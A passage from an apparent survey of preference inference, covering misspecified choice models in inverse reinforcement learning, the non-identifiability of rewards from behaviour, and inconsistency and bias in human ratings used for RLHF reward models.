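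Their experiments are more reassuring. In simulated grids, the observer assumed that choosers were noisily optimal, but the choosers either underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction or gave too little weight to the future. The error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the error in the observer's model. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, when simulated pilots misjudged their thrusters or had not finished learning the game.

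In a test with human data, the researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. These players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer first modelled the player as a near-optimal pilot, and the researchers then gradually mixed the imitation into that model. As they did so, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate. However, they were moving the model towards the players' actual behaviour, whereas a researcher who adds a bias by hand may add the wrong one. The observer also had only one number to infer, so there were few ways for the inference to go wrong.

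### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider the opposite extreme, in which the reward could be almost anything and the observer has unlimited data. They treat a choice model as a function that turns a reward into a policy. Let f be the model the observer assumes and g the one that people really follow. If the true reward is R*, people behave according to g(R*), and the observer settles on some reward R that explains this behaviour, so that

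f(R) = g(R*)

For the assumed model f to be robust to g, every R that solves this equation must be equivalent to R*. In addition, f must recover a reward equivalent to R* when f is true, and people must never do anything that is impossible under f.

Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether two rewards are equivalent. The weaker standard requires that the same policies be best under both rewards, and the stronger one requires that both rewards rank all policies in the same order. The stronger standard matters if someone will use the reward to choose between imperfect policies. The paper covers three models: perfect optimality, the Boltzmann model with values computed using the ordinary maximum, and the maximum-entropy model with the soft Bellman equation.

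| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies must match | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if people take the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong β |

Under the weaker standard, people's errors do not need to follow the Boltzmann model's exponential formula, as long as the best action is the most common one in every situation. The salad example violates this condition. If the diners had already liked salad more than fries, and the default had exaggerated that preference, the observer would have correctly inferred which dish they liked better but misjudged how much better they liked it.

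A wrong β is harmless even under the stronger standard, because it only rescales the rewards, but this holds only with unlimited data.

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about how actions lead to outcomes. This first analysis counted any difference between rewards, however small, as a failure, so a nearly correct discount factor might still give a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that this is not guaranteed. They measure the distance between two rewards by removing the parts that don't affect the ranking of policies, then scaling what is left to the same size. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Even a tiny error in the discount factor makes it impossible to guarantee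 a distance below 0.5, which is equivalent to a 60-degree angle between the rewards if they are pictured as arrows.

For example, suppose a reward function gives 99 points for entering a room and takes away 100 for leaving it the next day. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, the two cancel, because 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0. An observer who assumes this factor cannot tell from behaviour whether the reward function contains this pair of rewards or one a million times larger. If the person's real discount factor is 0.98, the pair is worth 99 − 0.98 × 100 = 1 point, and the larger pair is worth a million. The observer could therefore infer a reward function that looks harmless under her assumption but, with the correct discount factor, makes entering the room more important than everything else.

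The 2024 paper also proves that no continuous choice model, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, is robust to small changes in the observed behaviour. Someone who takes salad 50.1% of the time behaves almost identically to someone who takes it 49.9% of the time, but they have opposite preferences. The distance measure treats this as a complete reversal because it ignores how strong the preferences are. That seems too severe if diners barely care which dish they get. The discount example is more worrying because the mistaken reward there can have large consequences.

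Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the squared difference between reward parameters. By that measure, doubling every reward is a large error even though it changes no decision, and two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close even though they imply opposite preferences. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best and do not establish how often log-concavity holds. These are fair criticisms, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge most of them as limitations. But the pessimistic theorems are about the worst reward consistent with the data. An observer who considers only plausible rewards, such as a weighted sum of a few known features, may never consider the million-point room. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards could avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is not excluded.

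### Experts who are slightly wrong

An observer can also reduce ambiguity by watching the same person in different environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the observer picks the environment for each demonstration. In a test with 100 mazes, an observer who picked the most informative mazes from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as one who worked through the mazes in turn did after 100. The simulated experts in these tests chose exactly as the observer assumed.

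The paper also proves a bound for experts who do not. If a learner adopts the inferred reward and acts on it, then in each available environment, up to constant factors,

learner's loss ≤ (a term that shrinks with more demonstrations) + ε

where ε is the most that the expert's own mistakes cost her in any of the environments. No number of demonstrations removes ε, so the guarantee is roughly that the learner will end up no worse than the expert. If the expert's only departure from the model is a different β, ε grows at most with the square of the mismatch, so halving the mismatch cuts the bound to a quarter.

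The bound applies only if a single reward, close to the true one, explains what the expert does in every environment. This condition fails for most of the biases that matter here. A diner who follows defaults seems to prefer salad at one restaurant and fries at another, so no single reward explains both choices. A short-sighted chooser seems to value a small reward highly when it is near and not at all when it is far away.

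The closeness requirement is also very strict. With the trajectory length and noise level used in the experiments, the two sets of reward parameters can differ by only about 0.000005, where each set is a vector of length at most 1. This condition may be stricter than necessary, but under the current proof a model counts as "slightly wrong" only if it is almost exactly right about the reward and consistent everywhere.

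### Simple models and detailed models

More detailed choice models have their own drawbacks, so the most detailed one available is not necessarily the best. An observer has 1,000 orders from the diners described earlier, who like salad 0.5 less than fries. Of these orders, 950 are from when salad was the default and 50 are from when fries were. A fries default pushes the diners towards fries as strongly as a salad default pushes them towards salad. If the observer ignores the default, she infers a preference for salad of about 0.85, with a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of 0.07. The small standard error makes her confident in this wrong estimate, and she cannot detect the mistake using her model.

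If she allows for the default, her estimate is centred on the correct value, −0.5, but the standard error triples to 0.22 because the estimate now depends almost entirely on the 50 orders placed under the fries default. With fewer of those orders, she could not be sure of the sign.

The cue model also assumes that the two defaults have equally strong effects, which might be false. If the fries default actually adds only 0.5 to the log-odds of fries, the log-odds of salad under that default are −1. The model averages this with the 1 from the salad default and concludes that diners are indifferent. It fits both sets of orders perfectly, so the fit doesn't reveal the error. The flexible models that De Peuter and colleagues fitted to choices between voting districts had a similar problem.

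The simple model has a bias that more data cannot remove. The detailed model has more random error, which more data can reduce, and it is also biased if one of its details is false. An observer may reasonably prefer the simple model with few orders and a weak default, but not with many orders and a strong default.

### Why good predictions can hide the error

The usual way to choose between models is to fit them to some of the data and see how well they predict the rest. If all the orders come from weeks when salad was the default, this test cannot distinguish the context-blind model from the cue model. Fitting the context-blind model gives a preference for salad of 1, which predicts that 73% will order it. The cue model with a taste of −0.5 and a default effect of 1.5 also predicts 73%, as does one with a taste of 2 and a default effect of −1. All three have a log loss of 0.58 on new orders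 from such weeks, however many there are. The test therefore cannot detect the context-blind model's bias or show how uncertain the cue model's estimate of taste is.

Steinhardt explains the general problem in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*. A latent variable is something that a model uses but nobody observes, such as a person's utility. If the model is correct, then under some technical conditions, making its predictions as accurate as possible also leads to the correct latent variable. If the model is wrong, it may predict well even though the variable it labels "utility" is not what the person values.

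This differs from overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in a small dataset as if they were real. Steinhardt's illustration is a straight line fitted to a curve. For the curve y = x², the best-fitting line between 0 and 1 has a slope of 1 and is never off by more than 0.17. At x = 3, the same line predicts 2.8, but the true value is 9. A line fitted between 2 and 3 has a slope of 5. More data from either range would only make the estimate of that range's slope more precise.

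Steinhardt also imagines an analyst who infers people's utilities from the drinks they buy. People want cold drinks on warm days, but the analyst has no record of the temperature. The fitted model might explain the switching between hot and cold drinks by something else that varies with the weather, such as a summer discount. It might instead give less certain estimates of everyone's utilities, or place the utilities of hot and cold drinks closer together so that random error can explain the switching. Each of these can improve the predictions while distorting the inferred tastes. The distortion matters once someone wants to change the situation. The designer of a timber auction, for example, needs to know what the timber is worth to the bidders to predict how they would bid under different rules.

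Steinhardt proposes judging a model by how well it predicts in many different situations, including deliberately altered ones. In the restaurant, that means testing both models on orders placed when fries are the default. If the two defaults are equally strong, 12% of diners then take salad. The context-blind model still predicts 73%, and its log loss rises to 1.19, while the cue model's is 0.37. Such a test can expose a wrong model, but only in the situations the researcher tries, and Steinhardt concedes that researchers usually cannot observe the alternatives they care about. Even correct predictions in every possible situation would determine only the aspects of a person's utility that could affect their behaviour.

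## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences, beliefs and errors

Suppose an observer knows what a diner would order in every possible situation, including that she always keeps the default side dish. He still cannot tell whether she enjoys going along with the kitchen, trusts its recommendation or keeps defaults out of habit, and watching her for longer would not help.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the same problem arises for any behaviour. They write a person's policy π as the result of applying a planner p to a reward R:

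p(R) = π

The observer knows the policy π and has to infer the planner p and the reward R. Every reward is compatible with π, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and produces π. Three planner-reward pairs, which the paper calls degenerate, fit any behaviour. The table applies them to the diner and adds a more sensible explanation.

| Planner | Reward | How a helper would maximise the reward |
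|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for keeping the default, 0 for switching | Keep every default |
| Anti-rational (picks the lowest reward) | −1 for keeping the default, 0 for switching | Switch every order |
| Fixed habit | 0 for everything | Do anything |
| Trusts defaults as recommendations | Higher for better food | Find out which dish is better |

The diner's behaviour also fits the reverse of the sensible explanation, in which she wants bad food and her planner reliably gets her the opposite of what she wants. In general, if −p is the planner that negates a reward function and then applies p, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R.

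Two explanations of a person's behaviour can make identical predictions but lead a helper to do very different things. In physics, the choice between two such theories would not matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post that followed the paper, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires, and an engineer could use it and get every calculation right. For human behaviour, a commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and avoids heroin. The coffee could be a mistake, but so could avoiding heroin, since a person who tried it might well want more.

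A helper cannot avoid the problem by hedging either. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1, and the diner might want either dish. Serving the wrong dish gives a reward two units lower than serving the right one, and choosing by coin toss has an expected loss of one unit whichever dish the diner wants. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that no policy can guarantee an expected loss below half the worst possible loss.

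Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) conclude that observers need normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake or a true preference, because behaviour alone cannot supply them. They compare this to Hume's argument that no set of facts implies what ought to be.

### Preferring simple explanations

When several theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The standard formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces something. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory does not rule out the degenerate pairs and probably favours them.

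The shortest program for any planner and reward that fit the policy becomes a program for the policy itself with one short added instruction, which applies the planner to the reward. A few more lines define a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and a planner that picks the highest reward. If these additions total 100 bits, this fully rational explanation is at most 100 bits longer than the simplest explanation. Roughly the same is true of the other two degenerate pairs. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction, so an explanation and its sign-reversed version are about equally simple.

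A sensible explanation is probably much longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. We cannot tell from the prices alone how much of each was due to bias.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that sensible explanations are longer, which is a conjecture. A simplicity prior typically halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one. If the sensible explanation were 100 bits shorter than the degenerate ones, the theorem would still hold, but the observer would be almost certain of the right answer. A NeurIPS 2018 referee for *Occam's razor is insufficient* objected that the constant in the theorem could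 be large and that the submitted draft had not justified its assumption about complexity. The authors' reply convinced the referee about the assumption.

The conjecture seems plausible because a degenerate explanation can use any shortcut that a sensible one uses. Even if the shortest description of the diner's orders refers to her wants and beliefs, a program can use that description to calculate the orders and then classify all of it as habit. Specifying which part is the reward takes extra information. The argument about mirror images is weaker, since even a ten-bit difference in description length would give odds of about 1,000 to one, though those odds might favour the wrong version.

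Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help.

- Complexity depends on the programming language. In some language, the correct explanation is the single character "0", but nobody could pick out that language without already knowing the explanation.
- Counting running time as well as length penalises a planner that has to recalculate the policy for every available action. It doesn't penalise fixed habit with zero reward, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself.
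- Counting only the reward's complexity favours zero reward, and counting only the planner's favours full rationality.
- Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it should still allow mixtures, such as a person who is rational on weekdays and follows fixed habits at weekends.

### Beliefs and values

Cue-based accounts face a further ambiguity, because they explain choices by beliefs as well as values. Suppose that, compared with going without, Ann values carrying an umbrella at 3 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and gives rain a probability of 0.25. Ben values it at 1.5 and −1.5 and gives rain a probability of 0.5. Their expected values are

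Ann: 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0

Ben: 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = 0

Ann and Ben are both indifferent, and each product of probability and value is the same for both. If Ben values everything half as much as Ann does in the rain and one and a half times as much in dry weather, they will also agree about raincoats and picnics.

Giving Ann and Ben new evidence may not help to tell them apart. Suppose both know that a barometer falls before 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. When it falls, Ann's probability of rain rises to 57% and Ben's to 80%, so the umbrella is worth 1.29 to Ann and 0.90 to Ben. When it doesn't fall, the umbrella is worth −0.69 to Ann and −0.90 to Ben. If neither makes errors, they will make the same choice in both cases, as they will with any other evidence they interpret in the same way. Under the Boltzmann model, we could tell them apart by how consistently they choose,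 since at β = 1 Ann takes the umbrella 78% of the time when the barometer falls and Ben 71%. But that conclusion depends on the exact form of the noise.

An observer could use a forecast to tell Ann and Ben apart if both believed it. If the forecast is a 40% chance of rain, taking the umbrella is worth 0.6 to Ann, so she takes it, and −0.3 to Ben, so he leaves it. But the observer has to assume that they believe the forecast.

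A default creates the same difficulty, since it may have convinced diners that the salad is good or made asking for fries feel rude.

### What economists assume

A model of repeated decisions has even more unknowns, because it includes a reward for each action, the person's beliefs about what each action leads to, and a discount factor. With ten states and three actions, the choice probabilities contain 20 free numbers, but the model has 321 unknowns by Rawat and Rust's formula.

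Economists often reduce the number of unknowns by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Researchers can then estimate those beliefs from data on actual outcomes. They usually also assume a discount factor and fix the reward of one action in every state, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. This leaves as many unknown rewards as free choice probabilities, so researchers can calculate every reward exactly.

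If doing nothing is not worth zero, the model still fits perfectly but gives the wrong rewards. At β = 1, a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's observed probability always fits, because it gives every state a value of zero and so satisfies the soft Bellman equation. This explanation is a noisy version of the one in which the diner is fully rational and likes keeping defaults.

Rational expectations, the assumption that people's beliefs are correct, fits poorly with cue-based accounts, in which people can keep trusting a cue after it has stopped predicting value. An economist who makes this assumption will mistake the effect of an outdated belief for a preference.

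It can be more reasonable to assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server wants only to win the game. By also placing some restrictions on the form of the servers' beliefs, they could infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning.

Cao and colleagues prove that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes that the planner, which turns rewards into actions, is already known. The policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already covers every situation, so adding environments does not remove the ambiguity they describe. Some predictions are still safe, because every reward that fits the data implies them.

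Even knowing the planner may not be enough to identify the reward. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour of people who discount hyperbolically does not generally reveal enough about their reward to determine what would be best for them. For people who choose how attentive to be, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) derives inequalities that give a set of possible utilities and attention costs instead of single values.

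### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well preferences can be inferred under weaker assumptions about how a person plans. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Under that assumption, the same behaviour could still come from someone who has the opposite reward and plans to minimise it, so they also assumed either that the observer knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

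The planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward and predicts the person's actions. When the rewards for some tasks were known, the researchers trained the planner on those tasks, then held it fixed and adjusted the rewards in other tasks until its predictions matched the person's behaviour. When no rewards were known, they first trained the planner to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

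They tested both methods on 12 kinds of simulated chooser in small mazes, including hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners and ones that misjudged risks, with and without Boltzmann noise. They scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring how much true reward the plan obtained, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
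| Start near optimal, then learn the planner and rewards | 86.4% |
| Assume Boltzmann choice | 79.7% |
| Assume optimal choice | 67.0% |
| Learn the planner and rewards with no starting point | 2.6% |

The method with no starting point inferred almost useless rewards, but it predicted behaviour better than the others. When the researchers rearranged the walls, it correctly predicted 72% of an optimal chooser's moves, compared with 64% for the method that started near optimal. Starting near optimal therefore made the predictions worse but the inferred rewards far better.

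All five methods used a neural network that could plan only approximately. Replacing it with an exact planner that assumed near-optimal choice raised the score for optimal choosers to 98%. The exact planner also beat both learning methods for every biased chooser without noise, but it scored 9% for Boltzmann choosers. Better networks might reduce the loss in score from learning the planner, but the learning methods would still depend on their premises. The assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks is strong, since they may use different rules of thumb at work and in the supermarket. Assigned rewards have the same weakness as Ghosal and colleagues' calibration phase, since people may plan differently for their own goals.

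### Choices that conflict

Cunningham and de Quidt (2022), in *Implicit Preferences*, look for hidden preferences in choices that conflict with one another. In their main example, a hiring manager chooses between a man and a woman, each of whom has an MBA or a PhD. He picks the woman when their qualifications are the same and the man when they differ. If > means "chosen over", his choices form a cycle:

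woman with MBA > man with MBA > woman with PhD > man with PhD > woman with MBA

The choices form a figure 8 when drawn as arrows between the four applicants, and no fixed ranking could produce that pattern. Cunningham and de Quidt's model adds together an explicit value, which stays the same across comparisons, and an implicit preference, whose influence depends on the comparison. The model's crucial assumption, called dilution, is that an implicit preference for an attribute has more influence when the options also differ in other ways.

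Suppose the manager explicitly values hiring a woman at 2 and a PhD at 0.5. He also has an implicit preference for men, worth 1 when the applicants differ only in sex and 3 when their qualifications differ too. With equal qualifications, he chooses the woman by a margin of 2 − 1 = 1. He chooses the man with the MBA over the woman with the PhD by 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the man with the PhD over the woman with the MBA by 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5. An implicit preference for one of the degrees could not explain both choices of a man, because the two men have different degrees.

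The cycle reveals the direction of the implicit preference only under the dilution assumption. If implicit preferences were strongest in direct comparisons, the same choices would reveal an explicit preference for men and an implicit one for women. Some choices would still contradict the model, such as a cycle of four choices in which each pair of applicants differed in only one attribute.

Dilution also follows from three psychological theories that disagree about what the manager wants. He may prefer men but follow a rule that favours women when all else is equal. He may prefer men but want others to think he prefers women. Or he may consider sex irrelevant, yet have an unconscious association in favour of men that he can discount only when sex is the only difference. An employer who wanted to act on the manager's considered view would correct for the implicit preference only under the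 third theory, because under the other two that preference is sincere. Cunningham and de Quidt found evidence of implicit selfishness and implicit racial discrimination in published data, and those findings raise the same question of interpretation.

### Misread menus

A chooser may also misunderstand which options are available. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) model an AI system that recommends its favourite option from what it believes is the menu. If asked for an economics paper, for instance, it might recommend one from a political science journal. Their results apply equally to human advisers.

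Suppose we assume only that a recommender system never stops considering an option because the menu has grown. If it recommends paper Y when choosing from economics, and paper X when choosing from all of social science, it must have considered Y both times, so it ranks X above Y. If it never recommends paper Z, it may rank Z last, or it may rank Z first but never have considered it. All its recommendations could therefore suit a user whose preferences differ from the system's.

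The system's recommendations reveal its whole ranking under a stronger assumption, that its misreadings exactly preserve which menus contain which others. In effect, it mistakes any given option for the same option every time. Knowing only that the system always recommends something on the menu reveals nothing about its ranking, because it may have considered only the option it recommended. This resembles the diner with fixed habits, whose orders are compatible with any reward.

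### Where the missing premise could come from

People infer each other's preferences all the time, so they must be using some normative assumptions. In a later blog post, *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong suggests that people have similar models of one another. Nearly everyone agrees that someone who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. The people being judged would mostly agree. Armstrong attributes this to people using the same mental machinery to judge themselves and others. He proposes the normative assumption that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is evidence about that person's actual preferences and rationality.

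This premise excludes the mirror image and the diner who loves defaults for their own sake, because hardly anyone would interpret a person that way. It helps less with subtle errors. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People's models are also likely to be poor where cue-based accounts most depend on them. Half of the people in Cunningham's survey did not know that fog makes cars look further away, so asking them to judge a driver's mistakes would not reveal this error. A commenter on Armstrong's post adds that what people regard as their goals may be only signals to others.

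Stated beliefs can help separate belief from value. If Ann is indifferent between taking an umbrella and leaving it, and says the chance of rain is 25%, then for her the benefit of having it in the rain must be three times the inconvenience of carrying it when it is dry. If Ben is also indifferent but says 50%, the benefit and inconvenience must be equal for him. But these answers are useful only if the stated probability is the one that guides the choice, and under encapsulated inference even an honest answer may describe a different belief.

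If people make easy choices faster than close ones, the time they take is evidence of how strongly they prefer an option. *Time will tell* (2018) shows that response times often reveal which option someone prefers without any assumption about the distribution of the noise, which the Boltzmann model needs. Response times do not separate systematic errors from preferences, however, because a diner might order the default quickly out of habit, out of trust or because they like salad. Psychologists also use reaction times to measure unconscious associations, but Cunningham and de Quidt note that the interpretation of those tests remains controversial.

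An observer could also ask people to reflect on their choices and say which were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this gives a stable answer. They cite experiments from 1974 in which Slovic and Tversky asked people what it was rational to do in a puzzle about risky choices. People disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. The order of questions can also affect what people say about their values. Reflection can still correct errors that people recognise once someone points them out, but the observer has to decide which arguments to present and when to stop. Those decisions partly determine whose judgment counts, which is an ethical question.

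An observer might instead look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win his money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident play, that he does. An observer who sees only the call cannot tell which explanation is right, because the second reverses both her goal and her belief. If Alice were a program, a researcher could read the code and see whether it calls when its estimated chance of winning is high or when it is low. That works only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents it. With a human brain, the researcher would need further assumptions just to work out which activity represents winning.

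## Raters' judgments and users' clicks as evidence of preference

Developers use ratings of chatbot answers to train language models, and online platforms use records of what people click and watch to decide what to show next. These are two of the largest sources of preference data. Raters and users often have to choose before they know how good the options are, and someone else has arranged what they see. Their choices may therefore depend on cues as much as a diner's do.

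### Cues in a rating task

A rater comparing two answers about tax law or drug interactions may be unable to check either, so she has to judge by what she can see.

When software shuffles the answers, their order is unrelated to their quality, but it can still sway people. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody gave position as a reason. Shuffling makes this bias fairly harmless. Suppose one answer is better by 0.5 in log-odds, and coming first adds 1 to an answer's log-odds of being chosen. The better answer is chosen 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second, or 60% overall. A developer who ignores order will infer a difference of 0.40, which is too small but has the right sign.

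Shuffling the answers doesn't remove the effect of length, because the longer answer is longer wherever it appears. Length can be a valid cue, since a longer answer may cover more of the question. A confident tone can be one too, since people who sound sure of a fact have often checked it. But raters presumably learned to trust these cues from other people's writing, and training can make them less valid. If raters reward length and confidence, the language model learns to produce both, whether or not its answers cover more or are better supported. KTO needs only a verdict on one answer at a time, which removes the effect of order, but raters can still reward length and confidence in those verdicts.

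A reward model's bias towards long answers may not come only from its raters. Wu trained reward models on a public dataset of human comparisons and found a correlation of 0.16 between an answer's length and its score. When Wu flipped half the labels at random, which left no information in them, length and score still had a rank correlation of 0.39. A developer therefore can't conclude that raters preferred long answers just because the reward model scores them higher.

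The instructions and interface show raters what the developer wants. A rater who picks the more cautious answer after reading a page about avoiding harm may be reporting the developer's priorities more than her own.

### When the same rater disagrees with herself

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same item more than once. In the PRISM dataset, one rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to an exchange in which someone typed "Hello" and a chatbot offered to help. Of 683 pairs of near-identical items, 20% had scores at least 15 points apart.

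The paper sorts 44 such disagreements about items repeated exactly by their likely cause. It classes 25 as non-attitudes (answers from people with no opinion to report) and 14 as preferences people constructed on the spot. For example, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the reply seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. This sorting relies on the researchers' reading of each item, so the exact shares are uncertain.

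A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests they considered equivalent. In 17% of 281 comparisons, the same person's scores for the two requests differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by adjusting boron while suppressing automatic shutdown. The second request sounds more like an engineer's, and the rater may have inferred something about who was asking, which could justify a lower score but hardly a zero.

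The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Averaging over many raters would therefore not remove the effect of these inconsistencies, as it would if they were random. The consistent raters are not necessarily right, since someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 will be consistent automatically. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether excluding inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological measures explained little of the inconsistency, so developers could not easily screen for it in advance.

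Defenders of the noisy-rational model can reply that a person who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which is worth learning. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the contexts make different legitimate considerations salient. They object to inferring a weak preference when people have no preference or when their answers follow the wording or the order.

Working conditions might also bias many raters' judgments in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or distress during annotation changes which answers people prefer. A reward model would then learn preferences averaged over the raters' states, and more labels collected under the same conditions would not correct the bias. The paper proposes tests but has no data. Kleinberg et al. cite related medical research suggesting that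 radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning.

### Raters who defend the answer they rejected

Wu tested whether raters would notice if someone reversed their choices. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of the comparisons, a new page showed only the chosen answer, without an A or B label, and asked the participant to explain the choice. After four of the 20 comparisons, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that presented it as the participant's choice. Participants could therefore detect the swap only by remembering what they had read.

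The 50 participants each saw four swaps and pointed out 18 of the 200 in total, or 9%. Of the 50, 39 missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. The page then showed the other answer in its place, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness". In the original experiments, which used photographs of faces, people detected 13% of swaps.

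The explanations suggest that participants had not completely lost track of their choices. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the explanation described the answer the participant had chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. Some participants may have written from memory without reading the page. The explanation described the swapped answer in another 21% of these trials and was too vague to match to either answer in 35.5%. Language models did the initial coding, with some human checking.

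Choice blindness does not show that the original choices were arbitrary, because a person can have a good reason for preferring one answer, forget which answer they chose, and politely defend the other. Researchers would have to repeat the same comparisons with the same people to measure how stable their choices are. Agreement between people gives a rougher indication. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The dataset's creators had reported 63% agreement between researchers and raters, which is what two people would reach if each independently picked the better answer about three times in four.

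No reward model was trained on the swapped choices. In a separate experiment, Wu randomly flipped some labels in the public dataset and trained reward models of two sizes on it. The average gap in score between preferred and rejected answers halved when Wu flipped about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy in predicting people's choices hardly changed, falling by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

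Wu is partly right to see the stable accuracy as a warning that the usual test misses serious damage. With 30% of labels flipped, the smaller model reversed its ranking of about a fifth of the test pairs. But random flips have much the same effect as a lower β. They shrink the differences between scores without systematically changing which answer scores higher, and the size of the differences alone doesn't affect which answer is best.

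Errors did more harm when they fell on pairs that were hard to separate. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs that a reward model found hardest to separate, the reward signal nearly disappeared, whereas reversing the easiest 30% left it largely intact. If raters' mistakes are concentrated on close comparisons, an experiment with random flips will underestimate their effect. Wu found that language models acting as raters were more easily misled about their weaker preferences, but did not establish this for the human participants.

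### Letting a judge set β

No single positive β can represent a push towards the wrong answer. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, therefore give each label its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates D, the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The label's β is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

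where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with a 30% probability of bias gets a β of 0.88, and one with a 70% probability gets 0.12. The lower a label's β, the less it affects the reward.

D depends on the person's answer as well as on the question. In a puzzle by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Most say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Someone who avoids this mistake should keep a high β, even though the question tends to cause it.

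Separate values of β allow a minority of sound labels to outweigh a biased majority. Suppose three labels favour the biased answer and one favours the sound answer. If all four share any single β, the fitted reward favours the biased answer. It favours the sound answer only when the sound label's β is more than three times that of each biased label. In the earlier example, that ratio is about seven.

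Horter and colleagues tested this mainly on CogBias, a collection of questions designed to elicit 29 kinds of bias. They paired the least biased answer to each question with the most biased one, then constructed the labels themselves, usually marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the sound one. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model. Before this training, the language model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time.

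| Biased labels per sound label | Sound answers with β fixed at 1 | Sound answers with β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

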